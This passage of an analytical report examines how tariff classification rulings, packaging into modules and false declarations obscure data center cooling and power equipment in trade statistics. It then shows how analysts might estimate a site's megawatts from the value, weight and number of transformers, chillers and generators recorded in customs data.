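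Fujitsu appealed and lost. In *Fujitsu America, Inc. v. United States*, Chief Judge Michel (2005) wrote for the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit that classification depends on how the CDU operates, regardless of its purpose or its combined effect with the computer. The CDU moved heat from the chips to the water and then to the air, which was enough to count as a process. Michel also rejected a comparison with heat sinks, the finned metal blocks that customs officials had classified as computer parts. The one heat-sink ruling that discussed heading 8419 concerned an assembly designed to fit a particular Pentium processor.

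The decision matters for a search because even Fujitsu's CDU, which was about as specific to computers as a separate cooling machine can be, shares a heading with distilling plants and medical sterilizers. Other countries apply the same priority rule because chapter notes are part of the international HS, but American courts' interpretation of heading 8419 does not bind them.

### Liquid cooling for AI chips

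CBP reached the same result for a modern CDU in ruling N337843, *The tariff classification of a Coolant Distribution Unit from Mexico* (2024). The importer, Boyd Corporation, described a floor-standing cabinet with pumps, valves, a reservoir and plate heat exchangers. The pumps send fluid to plates next to processors, graphics chips and memory. The warmed fluid returns to the cabinet and passes its heat to chilled water from the building's supply.

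Boyd proposed classifying the coolant distribution unit under heading 9032, for automatic control instruments, rather than under a tariff code for computers, because a controller adjusts the pumps and valves. U.S. Customs and Border Protection replied that the controller was only one part of a system whose other parts change the fluid's temperature, and classified the unit under 8419.89.9585.

That line covers goods for which the tariff has no more specific line. Its official description has six levels below the heading, each containing the word "other," and the last is "For other materials."

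CBP has since used the same line for equipment with a different purpose. In March 2026 it classified a temperature control unit there in ruling N359553, *The tariff classification of a temperature control unit from South Korea*. In May it considered a similar product from the same company in ruling N361373, which has the same title. The second product heats or cools machinery in factories that make semiconductors and displays. The company calls both products "electric chillers," but CBP put at least the first under a different heading from the Canadian chiller.

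The eight-digit codes cover even more varied goods. Ruling H322641, *Tariff classification of a plastic recycling plant* (2023), put an entire recycling plant in 8419.89.95. A jump in a country's imports under 8419.89 could therefore come from a data center, a chip factory or a recycling plant. The American ten-digit lines often give analysts a narrower range for transformers, but even those lines don't separate CDUs from unrelated machinery.

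A cooling unit designed to fit inside a server rack is classified the same way. In 2016, CBP classified a liquid-cooling module that slides into a data center rack, takes its power from the rack and removes heat through a manifold. The importer asked for reconsideration, arguing that the module was an accessory made only for one model of rack. CBP refused in ruling H282901, *Request for reconsideration of NY 279024; Classification of heat exchange module* (2020).

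In that ruling, CBP relied on Note 2 to Section XVI, the part of the tariff that contains Chapters 84 and 85. Under this note, which is different from the one in the Fujitsu case, most parts that have their own heading must be classified under it, even when they are made for a larger machine. Because heading 8419 described the module, CBP did not need to decide whether it was also a computer accessory. CBP added that it saw no technical reason why the module could not cool other devices connected to the same manifold.

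### Cooling equipment recorded as computers

CBP classifies a cooler differently when it is attached to the chip. In the 2020 ruling, CBP distinguished the rack module from three liquid coolers that it had classified in 2010 under 8473.30, the subheading for computer parts. Those coolers were designed to be mounted on the motherboard, in direct contact with the processor.

CBP applied the same distinction to individual parts in ruling N311319, *The tariff classification of personal computer cooling components from Taiwan* (2020). It placed two water blocks, one for a processor and one for a graphics card, in 8473.30, but classified an acrylic distribution plate and a reservoir as plastic articles and a radiator without a fan as a copper article. It excluded the plate and radiator from 8419 because they were for personal computers and that heading does not cover domestic equipment. That reason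 would not apply to similar parts for a data center, so their code could be different.

CBP has not always drawn the boundary in the same place. In ruling M82308, *The tariff classification of a CPU Cooler and USB Beverage Chiller* (2006), it classified a liquid cooler used mostly in desktop computers under 8419.89. In 2020 it cited that decision with approval while also accepting the 2010 decision on coolers mounted on the processor. An importer of cold plates could find support for either code in these rulings.

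Some cold plates are made for batteries rather than computers. CBP classified an aluminum one as a battery part in ruling N348499, *The tariff classification of a cold plate from China* (2025), for the company XALT Energy. A search of shipping documents for "cold plate" would therefore find battery parts as well as parts for AI servers.

Cooling equipment is hardest to identify in trade statistics when it arrives inside a finished rack. Ruling N359764, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), concerns Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which Pegatron planned to assemble in Mexico and ship to the United States. Each rack has 72 graphics chips, four in each of 18 trays. Workers in Mexico install the trays in a rack with a coolant-filled manifold, then add the power module, network switch and cables. CBP agreed with the importer that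 the whole rack belongs in 8471.50.0150, a line for computer processing units.

The ruling was mainly about origin and trade preferences, but one detail is useful for reading Mexican trade data. The trays that enter Mexico from Taiwan and the rack that leaves with a cooling system added are both classified under 8471.50, so the cooling system affects only the value and weight recorded in the statistics.

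A cluster built from such racks would have no separate import records for its manifolds or for the cold plates already on its chips. The chillers and cooling towers outside the building would still have their own records, as would the CDUs if they arrived separately. Older air-cooled servers also contain cooling equipment, mainly fans and heat sinks, but they need more large machines to cool the surrounding air. The move to liquid cooling therefore shifts some cooling equipment from air-conditioning codes to computer codes.

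### One supplier, five headings

Equipment outside the rack can also fall under several tariff codes. Between August and December 2025, CBP issued at least five rulings on Chinese-made modules for one client, DeepCoolAI.

| Module | Ruling | Code | Main goods under the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator | N351449 | 8502.13.0040 | Generating sets |
| Fan wall | N353010 | 8415.90.8085 | Air conditioners and their parts |
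| Chilled-water storage | N354804 | 8479.89.9599 | Machines not covered elsewhere |
| Piping | N355590 | 8481.80.9050 | Taps and valves |
| Control cabinet | N356379 | 8537.10.9170 | Electrical panels |

The storage, piping and control modules are all part of the High-Efficiency Maglev Integrated Cooling Station, which chills water with a magnetic-bearing compressor. The fan wall has the same client and also needs a remote chiller, but CBP did not name the Cooling Station in that ruling, so the fan wall may work with the station or with another chiller.

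*The tariff classification of a cold storage module from China* (2025) describes the storage module as a container with an insulated tank, a pump, water-treatment equipment and electrical cabinets. If the chiller loses power, the module keeps chilled water flowing for about five minutes. DeepCoolAI's broker wanted to declare it under heading 8418 as a part of refrigerating equipment. CBP disagreed because the module only stores and circulates water that another machine has chilled.

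CBP classified the container as a whole using the functional-unit rule, Note 4 to Section XVI. When separate components work together to perform one clearly defined function covered by a heading in Chapter 84 or 85, the rule puts them all under that heading. The container's function was storing and discharging chilled water. No heading names that function, so CBP classified the container under heading 8479, which covers machines not covered elsewhere in the chapter.

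In *The tariff classification of a piping module from China* (2025), CBP counted about 29 steel valves and compared the assembly to a gas manifold that it had classified as a valve assembly in 2001. The broker had again proposed heading 8418. In *The tariff classification of a containerized control module from China* (2025), CBP classified the control module under subheading 8537.10, which covers low-voltage electrical panels, including the switchboards in any large building. An analyst who counts 8537.10 as electrical equipment will therefore include some cooling equipment by accident.

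The fan wall is a large frame of fans and water-filled coils that cools and dries the air in a data hall. The customs broker proposed classifying it as a complete air conditioner without a refrigerating unit. But in *The tariff classification of a fan wall module from China* (2025), CBP treated it as the indoor half of an air-conditioning system and therefore classified it as a part. The same subheading covers spare parts for bedroom air conditioners.

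How DeepCoolAI ships its goods could also change their tariff codes. CBP noted that the storage module would arrive without the station's chiller or pipes. If the complete station arrived in one shipment, the functional-unit rule might put everything in heading 8418, since the components would then work together to chill water. The statistics would then show one expensive refrigerating machine instead of separate entries for a tank, a set of valves, an electrical cabinet and a chiller.

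CBP rejected the broker's proposed code for three of the five modules. Importers don't have to request rulings, so another company with an identical fan wall or storage tank may declare it under the code that CBP rejected.

The rulings are of some use in a search because they link a named supplier to a set of products and codes. In *The tariff classification of Diesel Generator Module from China* (2025), CBP also recorded that the generator was for emergency power in data centers. An analyst could look for the same combination of codes in China's exports to a third country, although hospitals and factories buy goods under all of these codes. A builder hiding a data center could also order from a supplier that has never requested a ruling.

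### Cooling the 100 MW site

Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site chooses liquid-cooled racks, and the coolant removes 50 of the roughly 62 MW of heat that the computers produce. Air removes the other 12 MW. If each CDU can handle 1 MW and each fan wall 200 kW, the owner needs 50 CDUs and 60 fan walls. Chillers of 1 MW each, or about 280 tons, would have to remove all 62 MW, so the owner buys 62 of them. (These unit sizes and the split between air and liquid are assumptions, and a real site would have spares.)

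The CDUs add 50 units to 8419.89, the fan walls 60 to 8415.90 and the chillers 62 to 8418.69. The cold plates and manifolds are inside the racks, which are classified under 8471.50. Even if an analyst knew the capacity of every machine, adding them together would give 124 MW of cooling, twice the actual heat load, because the same heat passes first through a CDU or fan wall and then through a chiller.

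The chillers are the best of these three groups for estimating the site's size, since all the heat passes through them and some countries count them separately. But an owner in a cool climate could use outdoor air for part of the year, as DeepCoolAI's fan wall system does, or choose a design that needs few chillers. Replacing chillers with cooling towers would move the purchase from 8418.69 to 8419.89, which also covers the CDUs and the factory machinery.

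### What HS 2028 changes

The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* reports 428 new subheadings and 172 deletions in the 2028 edition of the HS, but the main changes do not concern data center equipment. The closest announced change concerns heat pumps, which MLex's *USITC requests public input on 2028 tariff code report adding major revisions* (2026) includes among the products amended in the American draft. A change to 8418.61 could interrupt Japan's series for liquid chilling units, but a new heat pump category would not identify data centers.

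The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022 – 2028* show whether a particular code has changed. They list new subheadings and existing ones whose scope has changed, alongside the old codes for the same goods. The prefix "ex" means that only some of the goods under an old code have moved. Electric toothbrushes, for example, move from 8509.80 to a new subheading, 8509.50, so a drop in trade recorded under 8509.80 in January 2028 need not mean that trade has fallen. Analysts would need the same caution with cooling equipment if the tables had a similar entry for 8418.69 or 8419.89.

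The tables have no legal force. For a few products they list several old codes, because countries had classified the same goods differently and the WCO's committee had not ruled which code was correct. National tables, where they exist, show which code a particular country used.

The United States also has to write the changes into its own tariff schedule. USITC published a draft in April 2026 and planned to send its final report to the president in December, according to its *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026). The draft includes provisional tables that link the current American codes to the proposed ones.

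A six-digit code for data center cooling would probably have to wait until HS 2033, which USITC's *Section 1205* lists as the next edition open to proposals. National lines can be added much sooner. USITC gave certified organic vodka its own ten-digit line on 1 July 2026 and could do the same for CDUs. A matching line in the US export schedule would be more useful for finding clusters abroad, as with the new line for industrial turbines.

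## How the same goods end up under different codes

Identical machines can appear under different codes for three reasons. Customs officials in two countries may interpret the same tariff differently, a supplier may build many machines into one product that gets a single code, or an importer may make a false declaration. Each distorts the published figures differently, so a correction that works for one can fail for the others.

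### Two countries, two readings of the tariff

AI servers provide a well-measured case. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, looked at three subheadings:

- 8471.50, for processing units such as complete Nvidia servers
- 8471.80, for other computer units, such as the boards that hold a server's AI chips
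- 8473.30, for computer parts, such as graphics cards

For July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan put more under the other two codes than under 8471.50. Since the totals agree, both countries were probably counting the same machines.

The economists solve this by adding the three codes together. Suppose a shipment of boards worth $10 million leaves Taiwan under 8471.80 and enters the United States under 8471.50. The American figure for 8471.50 is then $10 million higher than Taiwan's, and its figure for 8471.80 is $10 million lower. The two differences cancel when the codes are added.

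This works only if the sum includes every code that either country uses for the goods, and it is useful only if those codes cover few other goods. De Soyres and colleagues therefore leave out laptops, which have their own subheading, and use three codes, compared with about a hundred in the World Trade Organization's list of AI-related products. They warn that their total still includes some goods unrelated to AI and may miss AI equipment recorded elsewhere. The total also doesn't show how much of the trade was finished servers and how much was loose boards or gaming cards, which an analyst would want to know before converting dollar values into numbers of chips.

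Many large transformers have one power rating with their cooling fans off and a higher one with them on, so two customs offices could put the same unit under different codes if it is close to the 10,000 kVA limit between 8504.22 and 8504.23. Adding the figures for the two codes avoids this problem, but the total mixes substation transformers with the much smaller ones that feed individual buildings.

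For coolant distribution units, the sum would be correct but too large to be useful. An analyst would have to add the computer codes to 8419.89 to cover all three headings from the Fujitsu case. De Soyres and colleagues put world trade in their three codes at more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, and fifty cooling cabinets would not visibly change a total that large.

### Many machines in one box

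According to the same note, American imports under the line for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, are far lower than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. The economists think factories probably mount the chips on cards or in servers before exporting them. In that case, the chips are correctly recorded under a different code because they have become part of a larger article.

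Power equipment can disappear from its usual codes in the same way. Some suppliers sell complete electrical rooms, built and tested in a factory, that workers at the site only have to connect. In July 2026, CBP ruled on two of these "E-Houses," which a pipeline company planned to bring from Canada to pump stations in the United States. *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) lists where the parts came from:

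| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Variable-speed motor drive | Austria |
| Switchgear and automatic transfer switch | Mexico |
| Uninterruptible power supply and batteries | United States |
| Structural and architectural parts | South Korea, Canada, Taiwan and China |

CBP classified each E-House as a whole under 8537.10.9170, a line for low-voltage electrical panels, and gave its origin as Canada because assembly there had substantially transformed the foreign parts. American import statistics will therefore show electrical panels from Canada, without recording a power supply or any Austrian origin.

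CBP had already classified most of a data center under the same tariff line. *The tariff classification of electrical distribution enclosures from Canada* (2023) covers two "modular data centers" from the company CES. The larger was a 60-foot steel container with 24 tanks, in which servers would sit in a non-conductive cooling fluid. It also had racks, pumps, pipes, lighting, 24 power distribution units and four larger power cabinets. The customer would add the servers after import.

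The importer said that buyers used the containers for AI, cryptocurrency mining, telecommunications and other work. CBP concluded that the containers were not dedicated to any industry or machine and that their principal function was to supply power to whatever the customer installed. In a later ruling, based on a request from April 2025, CBP repeated the classification for the 60-foot model. The container therefore has the same ten-digit code as the pipeline company's electrical rooms and the control cabinet of DeepCoolAI's cooling station. The functional-unit rule can also give several machines one code, but here the machines were already inside a single container.

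Small differences can move a packaged unit to another code. An assembled electrical cabinet for more than 1,000 volts falls under 8537.20, where CBP placed a battery enclosure in *Tariff classification of steel cube for batteries fitted with electrical apparatus* (2026). In *Information for ruling 600005592* (2023), Britain's HMRC classified a shipping container fitted out as a mobile switch room under 9406.90, with prefabricated buildings. The switch room supplies power during the construction of offshore wind turbines, and it differs enough from the E-Houses that the two authorities may not disagree. However, a search limited to the chapters for machinery and electrical equipment would miss it.

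Some of the most useful evidence remains in trade statistics even when equipment is shipped in modules. The E-Houses and the modular data centers all crossed the border without the transformers that would supply them, and CES also shipped its air-conditioning units and "cooling pods" separately. A site's switchboards and backup power supplies would be recorded under 8537.10 if they arrived in such modules, but its substation transformers, which are too large to fit in a container, would normally be recorded under their own code.

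### Complete industrial plants in European statistics

Under European rules, even substation transformers can be recorded outside their usual code. The rules let statisticians group the parts of a complete industrial plant by tariff chapter, so that a company exporting a whole factory does not need a separate code for every machine.

The version of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 113/2010* (2010) that Britain kept after leaving the European Union defines an industrial plant as equipment that together makes up "large-scale, stationary units producing goods or providing services." Its article on industrial plants does not mention data centers, but they are large and stationary and provide services, so they appear to qualify.

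The special codes start with 9880, followed by the two digits of the chapter and two zeros. Exports for the hypothetical 100 MW site would fall mainly under two of them:

| Code | Equipment from the 100 MW site |
|---|---|
| 9880 85 00 | Transformers, switchgear, backup power supplies, batteries, diesel generating sets |
| 9880 84 00 | Chillers, coolant distribution units, servers |

In Britain, the plant must be worth more than £2.62 million, unless it is a complete plant being moved for reuse. A 100 MW site would easily exceed that. The regulation also makes quantities optional, so the published record might be a single monetary value for all the electrical equipment. An analyst could not convert that into megawatts without guessing what share of it was spent on transformers.

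The EU has kept the arrangement in a newer regulation, 2020/1197 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2020). Member states report the parts of a complete industrial plant only by chapter, both in trade with one another and in exports outside the EU. They normally report imports from outside the EU at the ten-digit level, and the exceptions for special types of goods still generally require eight digits.

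How much detail is lost therefore depends on where the goods come from and where they go. If a German company supplies a complete plant to a site in Poland, both countries' figures may show only the chapter. If it supplies a site outside the EU, Germany's export figures lose the detail, but the host country's import figures may still have it. This is a problem for analysts who use the exporting country's figures when the host country publishes little. If a site in the EU imports transformers from South Korea, the EU's import figures would still show them as transformers.

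### How economists detect false declarations

Packaging and differences in interpretation are lawful. False declarations are harder to measure because importers who make them try to leave no evidence. The best-known attempt, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004), compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. If some importers lie to save tax, reported imports should fall further short of reported exports where the tax is higher.

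Fisman and Wei used six-digit data for 1998, a year in which China kept one tariff schedule throughout. Their main sample had 1,663 products. For each, they calculated the gap as the logarithm of Hong Kong's figure minus the logarithm of China's, and then estimated

gap = a + b × tax rate,

where the tax rate is the tariff plus value-added tax. The estimate of b was 2.93, which means that each additional percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent larger. The average tax rate was 36 percent.

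A larger gap could mean that importers understated prices, declared goods as something else or left goods out altogether. To distinguish between these, Fisman and Wei made two further comparisons. They measured the gap in quantities as well as in values, and they added the average tax on similar products, meaning the others under the same four-digit heading. Each type of evasion should leave a different pattern:

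| Type of evasion | Gap in value | Gap in quantity | Larger when similar products have lower taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understated price | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration as a similar product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goods left out altogether | Yes | Yes | No |

Fisman and Wei found strong evidence of miscoding. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes. In the quantity data, the two taxes had roughly equal and opposite effects, so raising both by one percentage point would leave the gap about the same. The goods were apparently still entering China's records, but under the wrong code. In the value data, the product's own tax had the larger effect. Miscoding alone would not explain that difference, so Fisman and Wei attributed it to understated prices, for which their evidence was more limited. They found no sign that importers were leaving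 goods undeclared on a large scale.

In 1996, for example, China's highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by an average of 20 percentage points. The gap between reported exports and reported imports was 64 percent larger for the products with the highest rates. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, that difference fell to about 3 percent.

The method works on large groups of products but is of little use for any one of them. The average gap in the sample was negative, probably because Chinese officials counted some goods that had only passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong exports. Fisman and Wei reduced the noise by averaging the gaps for products with the same tax rate, which left 42 data points, but tax rates still explained only 23 to 28 percent of the variation in those averages.

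A builder who wanted to hide a data center would also have a different motive from a tax evader. Fisman and Wei could detect evasion because it rose and fell with the tax rate, but someone hiding a transformer from inspectors has the same reason to do so whatever the rate. They also found that for products fully exempt from tariffs, higher tax rates had no effect on the gap between reported exports and imports. This suggests that if a government waives import taxes on data center equipment, most importers gain nothing by miscoding it.

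### New tariffs and unknown error rates

For American imports, the incentive now depends heavily on where goods come from. The basic duty on the E-Houses is only 2.7 percent, and Fisman and Wei found little effect at the lower end of China's tax rates, which were much higher. But the United States has added large tariffs on goods from some countries, especially China. The White House said in an August 2026 report that companies increasingly send Chinese goods through Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand, Mexico and Cambodia to get lower rates, according to the law firm Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI*.

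Unlike a false product code, a false origin doesn't change the total recorded for a product. If an importer declares a Chinese transformer as Malaysian, the American import figure for large transformers from China is too low and the figure for Malaysia is too high. An analyst who used American records to estimate what Chinese factories export would therefore underestimate their sales.

The White House estimates that this practice costs between $10 billion and more than $100 billion a year in tariff revenue. That range is too wide to be much help in judging the figures for any one product, and it measures lost revenue, not the share of declarations that are wrong. Random audits would measure errors better. The US Internal Revenue Service once intensively audited a random sample of income tax returns and compared what people had reported with what they should have. With a similar audit of customs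 declarations, broken down by tariff code, an analyst could judge how far to trust a count of transformers or chillers.

Stricter enforcement could change the statistics. Cooley reports that CBP is developing an AI system to look for false origins, mismatched values and differences between trading partners' records, and to compare declared products with X-ray images. If importers respond by correcting their declarations, the imports recorded under some codes will rise and those under others will fall, even if the country buys the same goods as before.

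### National totals and single sites

Random coding mistakes distort national totals the least. Suppose a country imports 400 large transformers a year and importers give 5 percent of them the wrong code. That removes 20 from the total, but if importers also miscode about 20 other machines as large transformers, the total stays close to 400. The mistakes no longer balance when a neighboring category is much larger. If that category has 10,000 units and importers miscode 1 percent of them as large transformers, that adds 100 to the total, and the country appears to have imported 480.

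A consistent national practice, such as Taiwan's way of dividing up servers, creates an error that doesn't average out, but the error has little effect on growth rates as long as the practice doesn't change. Tax evasion is more misleading because it moves goods toward codes with lower taxes and changes when tax rates do. A sudden rise in imports under one code soon after a tariff change may therefore be a shift from a neighboring code. To test this, an analyst can check whether imports under the neighboring code fell.

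The 100 MW site in the earlier example needs two substation transformers, which are the clearest evidence of its size. If one mistake puts both under the wrong code, that evidence is lost, and the national total of 400 falls by only half a percent, which nobody would notice. Packaging is less damaging, but it can hide the backup power supplies, which, together with transformers and diesel generators, help distinguish a data center from other projects.

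Combining neighboring codes can bring the miscoded transformers back into the total, but it also brings in more purchases by other buyers. Two more transformers are even harder to notice in a combined category of several thousand units than among 400.

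## Estimating megawatts from value, weight and unit counts

Customs records give the value, weight and often the number of machines in a group, but not their electrical capacity. The imaginary Malaysian record from earlier listed $38 million, 900 tonnes and seven transformers. An analyst can convert any of these figures to megawatts by making an assumption about price or design, and much of the error in the estimate comes from that assumption.

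### Value

The simplest method is to divide the value by a price:

capacity in MVA = declared value ÷ price per MVA

But a large transformer costs much less per MVA than a small one. CLASP's *Design Report on Large Power Transformers* (2013), a study for the European Commission, estimates what manufacturers would charge for three sizes. The table shows the least efficient design of each size. The prices exclude transport and could be off by 10 percent.

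| Rating | Selling price | Price per MVA | Weight of core steel and copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MVA | €348,000 | €13,900 | 18.5 tonnes |
| 63 MVA | €480,000 | €7,600 | 36.5 tonnes |
| 100 MVA | €690,000 | €6,900 | 51.1 tonnes |

A 100 MVA transformer cost only twice as much as a 25 MVA one, so a million euros of imports could have been about 72 MVA of capacity in the smaller units or 145 MVA in the larger ones. Efficiency also affects the price. CLASP priced seven designs for a 100 MVA transformer, and the most expensive cost 41 percent more than the cheapest.

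These prices are too old to use for trade from 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), copper and electrical steel make up more than half the cost of a large transformer, so prices move with metal markets as well as demand. Recent contracts would be a better guide, but public announcements often leave out the capacity. In September 2026, the South Korean company Hyosung Heavy Industries announced orders from two American technology companies for data center transformers, with $163 million for 765-kilovolt units and $124 million for 345-kilovolt units. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) gives neither the number of transformers nor their capacity in MVA.

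### Weight

Weight is a better starting point because it depends on the design of the machine and not on the state of the market. A transformer's power is its voltage times its current. For a given frequency and set of materials, the cross-section of the core limits the voltage and the cross-section of the copper limits the current, so power grows with the product of two areas. Doubling every dimension makes each area four times as large and the power sixteen times as large, but the weight only eight times as large. Weight therefore grows as the 3/4 power of capacity:

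weight of one transformer = k × capacity^(3/4)

Here k depends on the design. *Transformer Design Trade-Offs* (2004), an engineering handbook chapter, also relates both weight and power to the product of the two areas, which engineers call the area product.

An analyst needs the rule in reverse. If n equal transformers have a total weight of W, each weighs W/n, and adding up their capacities gives

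total capacity = c × W^(4/3) × n^(-1/3)

where c is another constant that depends on the design.

CLASP's designs fit the rule well. Between 25 and 100 MVA, the weight of steel and copper in the table grows as the 0.735 power of capacity. The tank and the oil then add roughly as much weight again. The dealer TDI Group has advertised two used transformers for steel furnaces with a breakdown of their weight. The core and windings make up 49 percent of the total in TDI Group's *Transformer Electric Arc Furnace (EAF) Type 27.5 MVA* and 56 percent in TDI Group's *Transformer 2 Electric Arc Service 93 MVA*. On that basis CLASP's 100 MVA design would weigh about 100 tonnes complete, which gives a working formula for a single unit:

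capacity in MVA = 100 × (weight in tonnes ÷ 100)^(4/3)

The capacity implied by a given weight of transformers depends on the number of units. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of transformers arrive in a country. If there are ten units, each weighs 100 tonnes and can carry 100 MVA, for a total of 1,000 MVA. If there are three, each weighs about 333 tonnes and can carry about 498 MVA, for a total of nearly 1,500 MVA.

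For the seven transformers in the Malaysian record, the formula gives about 980 MVA, while the tariff code alone gives a range of 84 to 3,500 MVA. The formula's estimate assumes all seven are the same size, which gives the lowest total for that weight and number. Six units of 100 tonnes and one of 300 would come to about 1,030 MVA.

An error in the count matters less than an error in the weight. Doubling the count lowers the estimate by 21 percent, while doubling the weight raises it by 150 percent. An error in the count can still matter when a utility buys three single-phase transformers in place of one three-phase unit. The three together weigh more than the single unit would, according to the *Transformer and Inductor Design Handbook* (2004). If a customs declaration counts them as one item, the formula overstates their capacity by 44 percent.

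Differences in design cause the larger errors. The most efficient of CLASP's seven 100 MVA transformers contains 86 tonnes of steel and copper, and the least efficient contains 51. If the tank and oil are heavier in the same proportion, the working formula would give a rating of 200 MVA for the most efficient unit. The formula also overestimates the smaller furnace transformer, giving 46 MVA from its weight of 56 tonnes when its actual rating is 27.5 MVA. For the larger furnace transformer, it gives 95 MVA, close to the actual 93.

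Oil makes up almost a third of the smaller furnace transformer's weight, so if the same machine were shipped without oil, the estimate from its customs record would be 40 percent lower. The new American rule on nameplate weights removes this difference, but only in American data.

Even the rated capacity is an imperfect guide to physical size. Electrical Engineering Portal's *How to estimate transformer performance and characteristics* describes a measure called "sizing MVA," which is half the combined rating of all the windings. For a simple transformer with two windings, it equals the rated capacity. Among transformers that can all deliver 100 MVA, one with a third winding of 30 MVA has a sizing MVA of 115, one with taps that adjust its voltage by 12 percent either way has 113.6, and an autotransformer, in which the high-voltage and low-voltage circuits share part of a winding, can have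 87.5. Transformers for 50-hertz grids also need larger cores than those for 60-hertz grids, so a constant fitted to American equipment will overstate capacity in Europe.

### Turbines and chillers

The same reasoning gives different exponents for other machines. A gas turbine's output depends on how much air flows through it, so output grows with the area of the air passage while weight grows with volume. If engineers simply scaled one design up or down, weight would grow as the 3/2 power of output. A chiller's capacity depends mainly on the surface area of its heat-exchanger tubes, and adding tubes of the same thickness increases area and weight together, so weight grows roughly in proportion to capacity.

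| Machine | Total capacity varies as | Effect if 1,000 tonnes arrive as three units instead of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | W^(4/3) × n^(-1/3) | About 1.5 times the capacity |
| Gas turbines | W^(2/3) × n^(1/3) | About two-thirds of the capacity |
| Chillers | W | No change |

The turbine and chiller rows are rough approximations from geometry. Turbines derived from aircraft engines are much lighter than heavy industrial machines with the same output, so weight is a poor guide to output unless the analyst knows which kind arrived. But manufacturers sell turbines in a limited number of standard models. When a record covers a single turbine, its weight and value may be enough to identify the model, and the analyst can then look up its output in the catalog.

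For chillers, the analyst needs a typical ratio of weight to cooling capacity, again from catalogs. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers need separate ratios because an air-cooled chiller includes the fans and coils that release heat outdoors, while a water-cooled one uses a separate cooling tower for this.

### From MVA to IT power

Getting from transformer capacity to IT power takes three steps:

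IT power = transformer capacity × share in use × power factor ÷ site power per MW of IT power

The share in use allows for spare units. It is one half for two 100 MVA transformers if either can carry the full load, and two-thirds for three 50 MVA transformers if any two can. Utilities leave even more capacity idle, and CLASP assumed an average load of 40 percent of the rating.

The power factor is the ratio of real power to the apparent power, in MVA, that the equipment must carry. For a modern data center, 0.9 to 1 is a reasonable assumption. The last term covers cooling and other overheads, and is between 1.3 and 2.1 based on Parshall's range for cooling.

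The analyst first has to avoid counting the same power twice. The hypothetical 100 MW site has 200 MVA of substation transformers and 102 MVA of pad-mounted ones. These shouldn't be added to get 302 MVA, because every megawatt passes through the substation transformers and then the pad-mounted ones. It is better to estimate each voltage step separately and compare the results. Here the pad-mounted capacity suggests that about half the substation capacity is spare. If the site generated its own power, adding the turbines would count the same megawatts a third time.

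Suppose an analyst knows only that the site received two transformers weighing 200 tonnes in total, including oil. The table shows how the errors carry through the calculation.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity from weight, depending on efficiency | 100 MVA | 200 MVA |
| Correction for extra windings and taps | ÷ 1.15 | ÷ 0.875 |
| Share in use | 50% | 100% |
| Power factor | 0.9 | 1 |
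| Site power per MW of IT power | 2.1 MW | 1.3 MW |
| **IT power** | **19 MW** | **176 MW** |

The five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, the analyst can convert each range to logarithms and combine the half-widths as the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives a central estimate of 57 MW and an interval of 33 to 101 MW, compared with the site's true figure of about 62 MW. At 1 kW of IT power per chip, the interval corresponds to 33,000 to 101,000 H100s.

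Even if the manufacturer told the analyst that the two transformers total exactly 200 MVA, the interval would narrow only to 53 to 124 MW. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much of that capacity is spare, which customs records cannot show.

Estimating from chillers requires fewer of these steps, because a megawatt of chiller capacity in use corresponds to about a megawatt of IT power. The estimate still has to account for spare machines and outdoor air cooling.

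Backup generators provide another check, using figures for real data centers. Virginia had issued permits for more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. They average about 2.6 MW each. The environmental group Breathe Project puts diesel capacity at US data centers at 55 GW in 2024. Those data centers used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, or 23 GW on average, so they had about 2.4 MW of diesel capacity for each megawatt of average demand.

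These two averages imply that the fifty generators at the hypothetical site have 129 MW of diesel capacity and serve an average demand of 53 MW. The site draws 100 MW because its owner bought no spare generators and runs the chips at full load. An analyst who used the national ratio would therefore underestimate the demand by almost half.

The problem is worse for a national total. If a country imports 10,000 MVA of transformers in a year and the estimate could be off by 30 percent, the error could be as large as 3,000 MVA, fifteen times the combined capacity of the site's two substation transformers. Estimates of growth are more reliable than estimates of totals, provided the mix of designs stays the same.

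### South Korea's exports in September 2026

South Korea exported $278 million of medium and large transformers in September 2026, according to *중대형 변압기 수출 55% 급증⋯美 전력망 수요에 K전력기기 출하 확대* (Hong, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Unit value, the declared value divided by quantity, barely changed over the year but fell sharply over the month. Since value is unit value times volume, dividing the growth factor for value by the growth factor for unit value gives the growth factor for volume. Over the year, volume grew by a factor of 1.548 ÷ 1.008, or about 1.54.

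| | Compared with September 2025 | Compared with August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +54.8% | +12.7% |
| Unit value | +0.8% | −15.8% |
| Implied volume | +54% | +34% |

Hong concludes that volume rather than price drove the annual increase, and the arithmetic supports this. But the article doesn't specify whether volume means tonnes or number of transformers, which imply different capacities.

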